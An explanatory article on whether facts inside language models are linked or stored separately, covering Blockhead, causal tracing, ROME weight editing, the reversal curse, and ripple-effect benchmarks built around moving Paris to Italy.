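# Testing whether the facts and concepts inside a language model are connected

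## What it means for a model's knowledge of Paris to be connected

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Given the words "Paris is a city in", any current model continues with "France". This answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may hold a connected picture of Paris, in which the country, the museums and the local language are linked. Or it may have learned many separate responses to separate prompts, including this one. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by changing one thing, such as the country Paris belongs to, and checking which other answers change with it.

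An isolated mapping is a learned response to one kind of prompt that no other answer depends on, like one entry in a lookup table. A shared representation is one internal state that a model forms from many different inputs and uses for many different answers. A model may contain both. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and richer internal structures coexist in the same model, so it makes sense to ask which of them produces a given answer.

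### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is the pure case of the first explanation. It starts from every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has finitely many words, so the number of such strings is enormous but finite. Programmers pick out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

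The machine then only has to look up strings. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It will get through any hour-long conversation this way. Any wit in its replies comes from the programmers, and Block credits the machine itself with "the intelligence of a toaster".

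Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. Block concluded from it that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. For language models, we need only the narrower conclusion that we cannot tell from a record of questions and answers, however long, what process produced the answers. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) puts this formally by saying that a lookup table can implement any finite function that a richer process can.

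Millière and Buckner (2024) take this worry seriously in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to find, and the training text of a large model covers a good part of the internet. A model may therefore answer test questions correctly because it has memorised the answers. They believe that language models are more than Blockheads, but they suggest treating "this model is a Blockhead" as the null hypothesis and looking for evidence that refutes it.

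The obvious evidence that a model's knowledge is connected would be a right answer to a question it could not have looked up. In Yetman's example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. This test works well when the domain is small enough. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on division modulo 97 and held back some of the problems. Within 1,000 training steps the network got at least 99% of the training problems right, but for tens of thousands of steps after that it got almost none of the held-back problems right. By about step 79,000 it could solve those too. Its score on the training problems alone would not have shown this change.

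Paris is a less clean test case because people have written so much about the city that almost any simple question about it probably appears somewhere in the training text. A lookup table can also be fuzzy, giving acceptable answers to new inputs by matching them to similar ones. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that sorts words by their letter pairs. Even if "kitty" is new to the system, it outputs *chaton* because "kitty" shares most of its pairs with "kitten". Yetman argues that the bins into which such a system sorts its inputs are already learned representations, so the fuzzy table is not an alternative to the representational account. That is fair, but it sets a rather low standard for what counts as a representation. A bin of similar spellings doesn't help in working out which country the Louvre is in. For Paris, the important questions are how much information one internal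 state combines and how many answers depend on that state.

### Why researchers change something

A tester could ask a model every possible question and still not know whether its knowledge is connected. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so the picture a network draws is a complete record of its behaviour. Two of these networks draw the same skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved the first by repeatedly choosing which pictures to breed from. Kumar and colleagues produced the second with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors.

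The two skulls look identical, but the networks behaved differently when Kumar and colleagues varied single weights. In the first network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In the second, changing any weight distorted the image in a meaningless way and almost always broke the face's symmetry. The first network seems to store the pattern of half a face once and use it for both sides, while the second has built the two sides from unrelated pieces.

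These are toy examples, and Kumar and colleagues present the step from skulls to language models as a hypothesis. Their evidence from language is thin. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong in all three. A single procedure for adding should have given nine both times. Kumar and colleagues concede that such symptoms fade in larger models, but say that the underlying fracture may survive.

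The general point has support beyond the GPT-3 example. Sheppard and colleagues trained two networks to draw the same butterfly, one of them with an extra objective that rewards regular internal patterns. The networks produced nearly identical pictures but differed internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that models in general can behave identically even though one relies on robust features and another on brittle shortcuts.

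Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which can be used to get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre or between any other two points. Someone who had memorised enough routes might do just as well on every trip anyone asked about. But if a bridge closes, one change to the map corrects every route that crossed it, while the memorised routes have to be corrected one by one.

The change also has to be made to something the model uses to produce its answers. Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy by the AI researcher Kenneth Li about a crow that sits outside a window while two friends play the board game Othello and call out their moves. The crow cannot see the board, yet it starts calling out legal moves. The players then find seeds on its perch, arranged in a grid that matches the position on the board. This suggests that the crow uses the seeds to follow the game, but they might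 have no effect on its calls. So the players rearrange a few seeds, and the crow comes back and calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. This is strong evidence that the crow was using the seeds.

A researcher gets the model to place Paris in Italy, then asks it other questions. If the old answer was an isolated mapping, only the model's answer about which country Paris is in changes. If other answers depend on the state that the researcher changed, they change too. This spread is called propagation, or, in much of the literature, the "ripple effect".

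### Two kinds of connection

The experiments look for two different things under the name of connection, and a model could have either without the other.

One sense of "connected" is that the model recognizes the same concept across wordings, languages and tasks. "Paris", "the French capital" and the Chinese name for the city should all lead to the same internal state, whether the model is translating a sentence or answering a multiple-choice question. The best-known example of such a state is a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge that, as Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responds to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, even indirect ones, and it reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum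 and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern affects what the model writes and is not just a by-product of reading about bridges.

The other kind is the bearing of one fact on another. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), give the example (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). Take two triples about Paris:

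- (Louvre, city, Paris)
- (Paris, country, France)

Together, the two triples imply a third, (Louvre, country, France). If the country in the second triple is changed to Italy, the country in the third must also change to Italy. A question that needs both facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre stands?", is called a multi-hop question.

Beckmann and Queloz make nearly the same distinction. They separate the grouping of many descriptions under one concept from the factual links between concepts, such as the link from the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco. A model could have the first without the second. It might treat every name for Paris in forty languages as the same city, yet store the Louvre's country as a separate entry with no link to Paris. If we then edited the model to place Paris in Italy, it would still place the Louvre in France.

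A change can also spread too far. Meng and colleagues, who edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, say a change in knowledge should generalise, meaning that it holds up in new wordings and contexts, and be specific, meaning that it leaves other facts alone. A model edited to place Paris in Italy should still place Lyon in France. If it starts placing every French city in Italy, it has propagated something other than the edited fact.

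### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most of the experiments depend on a few of their parts. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

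The vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps. Write h for the vector at one position as it enters a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes:

h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The result, h″, goes to the next layer. Because each step only adds, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers can therefore ask what each layer contributed.

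Attention moves information between positions. In a sentence about fish and mud, it brings those cues to the position of "bank", where the model can then interpret the word as a riverbank. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and seems to recall most of the facts. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, when the vector at some position stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, the MLP adds a vector made of about 0.9 parts "San Francisco", 1.0 parts "completed in 1937" and 0.8 parts "designed by Joseph Strauss". Attention can then carry whichever of these facts is relevant to the position where the model predicts the next word.

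"Parts" is meant fairly literally here. Much evidence suggests that models represent a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, so a vector that points far along the Paris direction represents a text closely related to Paris. Researchers call this kind of internal representation a feature. Models appear to represent many more features than the vectors have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, so changing a vector along one direction can disturb other features. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that successfully steers a concept may be only one of several places where the model represents it.

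It also matters whether a number is a weight or an activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The model computes its activations, including the residual stream, afresh for each prompt. Its learned knowledge of Paris is therefore in the weights, while its interpretation of the current sentence is in the activations.

### Reading a model and changing it

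A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and a constant, and checks whether the total is positive. Probes are popular and take little compute, but as Barez and colleagues stress, they show only that the information is present. Yetman's map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to intervene, which they can do in three places.

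They can change the weights. This kind of edit aims at the stored fact, and it stays in force for every later prompt.

Researchers can change the activations while the model runs. In a swap, they replace the part of the activations that represents one thing with the part that represents another, such as France with China. The change lasts for a single run and leaves the weights as they were. A swap tests which later computations use the replaced part, but it gives much less evidence about how the model stores the fact.

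Researchers can also change the text the model is given. They can write in the prompt that Paris is now in Italy, or train the model further on documents that assume this. Further training also changes the weights, but the training procedure determines which weights change and by how much, whereas in a direct edit the researcher chooses where to make the change.

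## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome by editing weights

In 2022 Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, using a method called rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME changes one matrix in one layer of a transformer so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. They built it to test a hypothesis about where models store facts, not as a practical way to update those facts. Their main results come from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Both are very weak by 2026 standards.

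### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

To decide which matrix to edit, Meng and colleagues first used causal tracing, which damages a prompt and then repairs the model's activations one piece at a time. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The tracing takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its activations.
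2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token position and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information that the model needed. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect of that vector:

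indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one clean vector) − P(Seattle, with noise only)

Meng and colleagues repeated this for every position and layer, on 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a vector in a late layer at the end of the prompt recovered much of the loss, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from that position. Restoring a vector in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, also helped, which they had not expected. At layer 15 of 48, restoring that single vector recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

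Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring only MLP outputs at that position, ten layers at a time, recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When the researchers froze the MLPs at their noisy values, restoring clean vectors in the lowest layers stopped helping, so these vectors seem to matter because of what later MLPs do with them.

From this they proposed that the middle MLPs recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. At "Needle" the model has not yet read "is in downtown", so it has to recall several facts about the Space Needle before the prompt shows which one is needed. This pattern is an average, and some facts don't fit it. When GPT-2 XL recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the important token is in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly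 matters.

### Writing a new value into an MLP

An MLP contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector of activations, k. The second, W, turns k into the MLP's output, v = Wk. ROME treats W as a memory in which the key k identifies a subject and the value v encodes information about it. The entries all share the same numbers in W, unlike the rows of a lookup table, so changing one can disturb the others.

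Let the columns of a matrix K be all the keys already in the memory, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the W that brings WK as close as possible to V. They then look for a new matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value v\* for the key k\* and otherwise fits the old entries as well as it can:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖, subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

This problem has an exact solution:

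Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The symbols mean the following:

- **k\*** is the key for "Eiffel Tower". The researchers put 50 short random texts in front of the name, run the model on each, and average the activations at the name's last token.
- **v\*** is the new value. They find it by gradient descent, adjusting the MLP's output vector until the model completes a prompt about the tower's location with "Rome". The weights stay fixed during this search. A second term in the objective penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
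- **C** is KKᵀ, which records how strongly the components of the keys vary together. Nobody has a list of the keys in GPT-2, so the researchers estimate C from Wikipedia text.
- **Λ** is a vector proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the new value and the one W currently returns.
- **ᵀ** turns a column of numbers into a row.

The derivation of the formula starts from WC = VKᵀ, which holds if W is the best fit to the old entries. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

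For the Eiffel Tower's own key, the update adds the missing v\* − Wk\*. For any other key k, it changes the output by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which measures how much k overlaps with the tower's key. A key with no overlap keeps its old value, while a similar key gets part of the change. The edit therefore changes the layer's output only where the activations in that layer resemble those for "Eiffel Tower".

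### What CounterFact counts as success

To test such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each with a false statement for an editor to insert. They chose falsehoods that the unedited model considers unlikely, because an edit is too easy if the model half-believed the new answer already. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the main measures are:

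- **Efficacy:** is "Rome" now more probable than "Paris" on the prompt used for the edit?
- **Paraphrase:** is "Rome" also more probable when the prompt has different wording?
- **Neighbourhood:** is "Paris" still more probable for similar subjects that have not moved, such as the Louvre?

Each score is the percentage of test prompts that pass. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is low if any of them is low. The table shows some of the 2022 results. Finetuning here means ordinary further training of one layer on the new statement, and the constrained version limits how far any weight can move.

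| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, finetuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained finetuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, finetuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
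| GPT-J, constrained finetuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

All the edits worked on the original prompt. But finetuned GPT-J also gave the new answer for almost every neighbouring subject, and constrained finetuning failed to produce the new answer on about half the paraphrases. ROME did well on both neighbouring subjects and paraphrases.

ROME's edits also affected longer passages of text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. The edited model did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor, whereas models edited with some rival methods did. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from constrained finetuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to pick ROME's as more consistent with the new fact, but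 they found them somewhat less fluent.

These are good results, but the paraphrases in CounterFact all keep the subject's name, so each one produces the key k\*. A high paraphrase score shows that the edit still works when the words around "Eiffel Tower" change, but not whether it works when the name is missing.

### Leaving the tower's name out of the prompt

In 2022, AI alignment researcher Jacques Thibodeau tried this edit, mostly on GPT-2 and sometimes on GPT-J. When he asked the edited model how to get to the Eiffel Tower, its directions went past the Colosseum. The change seems to have spread to related facts, since the edit targeted only the word "Rome".

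Thibodeau then tried prompts that left out the Eiffel Tower's name. The edited model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", as if it had not been edited. When the prompt said Paris instead of Rome, the model still named the Eiffel Tower, and in one case it went on to say that the tower was in Rome. He reversed many other edited facts in this way and got the same result each time.

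The edits also failed to carry over to descriptions of people. Thibodeau changed the native language of Danielle Darrieux, the French actress who starred in *The Earrings of Madame de…*, to English. The model then gave English whenever the prompt contained her name, but still gave French when he asked for the mother tongue of the film's lead actress. He also changed Jeff Bezos's native language from English to French. When the prompt named Bezos, the model gave French as his native language and Paris as his birthplace, but when the prompt described him as the founder of Amazon, it gave his mother tongue as Spanish.

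In another test, he edited the model to say that cheese comes from cow dung instead of milk. The edit didn't change the answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it sometimes changed the answers for "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda". The probability of "milk" fell for every kind of cheese he tested. An edit to "cheddar" affected "cheese" more than it affected "cheddar".

In the cheese results, an edit to one word changed the answers for other words. This contradicts a literal reading of one possible conclusion from all this, that GPT-2 has no concept of the Eiffel Tower, only associations between certain tokens. The update formula predicts such changes if the keys for "cheese" and "cheddar" overlap. But overlapping keys are much less than a concept of cheese. Someone who learned a surprising fact about cheddar would not revise their view of cheese in general more than their view of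 cheddar.

The formula also predicts the failures. A prompt about "the famous tower in Rome" doesn't contain "Eiffel Tower", so the change to W has almost no effect unless some other position produces a similar key. The model has to get from "Rome" to the name of a tower using weights that the edit didn't change. This shows that GPT-2's answer to "which tower is in Paris?" does not depend on the entry that ROME changed.

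The actress example is weaker evidence. Thibodeau's question about her is a multi-hop question, and GPT-2 may never have been able to identify the film's star. It could have produced "French" from the title alone. The Spanish answer for the founder of Amazon also suggests that GPT-2 didn't identify the person described, because a model that had identified Bezos would have output French if the edit worked and English if it didn't. One would want to check that the unedited model could identify these people from the descriptions before attributing the errors to a missing connection.

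The edit also doesn't determine the right answer to every question. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which is now the famous tower in Paris? Thibodeau raised this question, and one reader of his tests concluded that editing a model's understanding is an underspecified task.

### Facts that models learn in only one direction

Perhaps it is unfair to expect the edit to work in reverse, since models also struggle to reverse facts learned in ordinary training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some people the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, and the training data also included facts about a third group in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts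 are reversible.

Given a description, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training, but almost never if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the dataset. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so its difficulty is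 with facts stored in its weights.

The likely cause is the training objective. A sentence in which A comes before B trains the model to predict B from A but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer. One block of its weight matrix holds the forward facts and another would have to hold the reversed ones, but training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at exactly zero.

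So Thibodeau's reversed prompts don't reveal a defect peculiar to ROME. Meng and colleagues had already noted in their own paper that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. But this defends the editing method and not the model. If ordinary training also stores "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" separately from "the famous tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower", then the model's knowledge really is disconnected in this respect.

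Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, traced the difficulty to how models represent names. They first trained small transformers with a single ready-made vector for each person, which was the same whether that person was the subject of a fact or the answer. The models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (a score of 1 means the right answer always ranked first). When Wang and Sun replaced the vectors with two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, regardless of model depth.

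Their explanation is that a transformer represents a name in its input in the lower layers and a name it is about to output in the upper layers, and training doesn't make the two representations match. A person who reads about "the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics" and about the political centre of the French Revolution recognises Paris in both descriptions and attaches what they learn to the same city. A transformer may have separate representations of Paris for input and output. When Wang and Sun trained models to predict the internal representation of a name instead of its tokens, the models learned to reverse facts, though the researchers had to specify where in the network to find that representation.

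Other changes to training also help models answer reversed questions, but may not fix how they store the facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, so they sometimes had to predict A from B. BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, then answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about the invented celebrities correctly. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that predicts the next token, scored 45.0% with a version of this training and near zero without it. When the researchers stopped hiding the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%.

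They then compared the internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a probe could not distinguish the shift between a fact and its reverse from the shift between two unrelated facts. This suggests that the models had learned the reversed fact as a separate entry. The probe could detect only simple linear relations, so a more complicated link may exist. Still, a model can evidently answer in both directions without one shared representation of the fact.

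Larger models show a much smaller gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each model, it counted only the facts that the model could reproduce in their original context. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these when asked in the original order (where did Oasis first play?) and 74% when asked in reverse (who first played there?). Letting it reason before answering shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the models.

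Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish this, because if "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and recall the Boardwalk, which needs only the forward fact. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model write down candidate bands and check each one. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps the model recall what it has stored, but a model that stored the association in only one direction and searched well might score about the same.

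### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

ROME's success looked like evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where GPT-2 keeps its facts. Tracing located facts in the middle MLPs, at the end of the subject's name, and edits there worked best on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing also shows the best place to edit an individual fact. If tracing locates one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, each should be easier to edit in its own layer.

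They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each of them at several layers. To measure success they used the rewrite score, the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were, if anything, slightly less successful for facts that tracing located in that layer. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

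ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain. But they got much the same result with other editing methods, including finetuning, and with the paraphrase and neighbourhood measures. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing a fact's location ought to help. In the most favourable case, which copied the noisy prompts of causal tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

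They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough "Rome" from one layer can outweigh a "Paris" from several others. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. On this view, tracing may correctly show where the model gets "Paris" from, but a successful edit in another layer doesn't confirm that location.

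An intervention can work through a part of the network the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three internal units hold (x, 0, x), and it computes the output as twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. For an input of 3, the units hold (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3.

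Suppose a researcher tries to make the network behave as if the input were 5 by changing only the component of its activations along the direction (1, 1, 0). The units become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as intended, although the third unit, which normally carries the number, still holds 3. The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to choose between two names. Replacing all the activations of one MLP layer did not move the model towards the other name, but replacing only their component along a single direction moved it almost halfway.

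ROME finds v\* by searching for any output vector that makes the model say "Rome", so it could use such a route. Even if it doesn't, the edit may leave the old fact in the model. That would explain why GPT-2 put the tower in Rome when the prompt named the tower and in Paris when it didn't. Thibodeau's tests would then be stronger evidence that the edit is isolated than that the model's knowledge is isolated. The reversal experiments don't override an existing fact, so they are better evidence that models store some facts separately, but they cover only the two directions of a single fact.

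## Listing what should change if Paris were in Italy

Editing a language model to place Paris in Italy should change much more than that fact and its reverse. The Louvre would be in Italy too, though the Seine would still flow through the city. Researchers can measure how well an edit propagates either by looking at everything that changes afterwards or by listing beforehand what should change.

### Reversing one claim and watching the others

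*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) studied models with about 100 million weights that labelled claims as true or false. The researchers trained a model to reverse its answer on one claim, recorded every other answer that changed, and repeated this for each claim in the dataset. They drew the results as a belief graph, in which each claim is a point and an arrow runs from claim A to claim B if reversing the answer on A also changes the answer on B.

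For 10,444 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the graph had 1.88 million arrows, about 1.7% of all possible ones. The part of the graph that Hase and colleagues printed contains claims about Middle-earth, the Chrysler Building, the singer Bessie Smith and the film *Despicable Me 2*. They saw no reason why some claims were connected and others weren't, and whether one belief affected another appeared "essentially random" to them.

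If reversing claim A changes claim B, and reversing B changes claim C, then reversing A should also change C. This happened 67% of the time on FEVER, far more often than if the changes were randomly distributed among the claims. But it may only mean that some answers change easily. One claim in twenty changed in response to more than 1,088 different edits, and when C is a claim like that, reversing A will often change it by chance. On a second dataset the figure was only 24%, compared with about 13% across all possible pairs of claims.

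A belief graph shows what changed, but someone still has to judge whether it should have. The second dataset made this easier because it came with pairs of claims in which the first implies the second, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain." *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (2023), the published version of the same work, reports that after an edit to the first claim, the models gave the right answer on the second 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the editing method.

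### The six criteria of RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, listed beforehand what should change after each edit, and covered many more kinds of consequence. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. They give its size as 5,000 edits, though the subsets they describe add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts new to Wikidata, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. The edits to random and popular subjects are false, such as making London the capital of France. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 test questions on average.

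Treat a model's knowledge as a set K of triples (e, r, o), where e is the subject, r the relation and o the object. An edit replaces (e, r, o) with (e, r, o\*). Its ripple effect is the set of triples that someone would have to add, change or delete for K to describe the world after the edit. Cohen and colleagues call the size of this set the severity of the edit. In their example, moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it changes the Colosseum's country and much else, whereas giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes little. Nobody can list the whole set, so they test only facts within two steps of the subject or object. (MQuAKE, a benchmark from the same year, concentrates on chains of facts.)

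For the opposite move, (Paris, country, France → Italy), the six criteria work as follows:

- **Logical generalisation:** conclusions that follow from the rules of a relation should hold after the edit. Location is transitive, so (e, location, o\*) and (o\*, location, z) imply (e, location, z). The United Nations classes France as Western Europe and Italy as Southern Europe, so Paris would now be in Southern Europe.
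- **Compositionality I:** the model should combine the edit with what it knows about the new object. Given (o, r′, z) and (o\*, r′, z\*), the answer to the two-step question "e, then r, then r′" should change from z to z\*. The dialling code of the country Paris is in changes from +33 to +39.
- **Compositionality II:** the model should combine the edit with facts that lead to its subject. Given (e′, r′, e), the answer to "e′, then r′, then r" should change from o to o\*. The country of the city where the Louvre stands changes from France to Italy.
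- **Subject aliasing:** if e′ is another name for e, then (e′, r, o) should become (e′, r, o\*). The City of Light is in Italy.
- **Preservation:** if a relation can have several objects, adding o\* should leave every other (e, r, o′) in place. Paris has only one country, so we have to turn the edit round to get an example. Adding Paris to the cities of Italy should leave Milan among them.
- **Relation specificity:** facts about e whose relation doesn't depend on r should stay the same. The river through Paris is still the Seine.

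The last criterion requires someone to decide which relations depend on which. Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for 54 relations and wrote rules for computing the new answers. For example, if a person's mother changes, their siblings, aunts and uncles can change too.

### A test set for Paris

A small test set for the Paris edit might look like this:

| Question | Before | After | What it tests |
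|---|---|---|---|
| In which country is the city with the Louvre? | France | Italy | Propagation |
| What is the dialling code of the country Paris is in? | +33 | +39 | Propagation |
| What is the capital of the country Paris is in? | Paris | Rome | Propagation |
| In which country is the City of Light? | France | Italy | Propagation |
| Which river flows through Paris? | Seine | Seine | Excessive spread |
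| In which country is Lyon? | France | France | Excessive spread |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Open | Nothing |
| What language do Parisians speak? | French | Open | Nothing |
| What is the currency of the country Paris is in? | Euro | Euro | Not propagation |

The edit leaves some answers open because it changes one triple without giving any history. France has lost its capital, and nothing in the edit favours Lyon over Marseille as the new one. The language Parisians would speak is also uncertain, because it depends on whether Paris has just become Italian or always was. Cohen and colleagues count the language spoken in Rome among the things that would change if Rome were in France. But South Tyrol passed from Austria to Italy after the First World War, and most people there still speak German. A tester who marks "French" as wrong has therefore assumed one of these histories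 without saying so. An edit to a real fact may never have a single correct set of consequences.

A city's currency depends on its country, but France and Italy both use the euro, so a correct answer to the currency question is no evidence that the edit propagated. An answer of "lira" or "dollar" would still indicate damage. Cohen and colleagues generate their Compositionality I questions from the Wikidata facts about the new object, and any such procedure will produce some questions like this unless someone removes them.

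Aliases also need care, because "the French capital" refers to Paris before the edit but may refer to another city, or to none, afterwards. RippleEdits leaves out questions like the one about Lyon because CounterFact already has questions about neighbouring subjects.

The model must also know the supporting facts. If it has never learned Italy's dialling code, it can't answer +39, however well it has connected Paris to Italy. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted a test question only if the model had given the original answers before the edit and the edit had changed the target fact itself. For GPT-2 XL, this filter left 29% of the questions about recent facts and 71% of those about popular subjects. For GPT-3, it left 94% of the questions about popular subjects.

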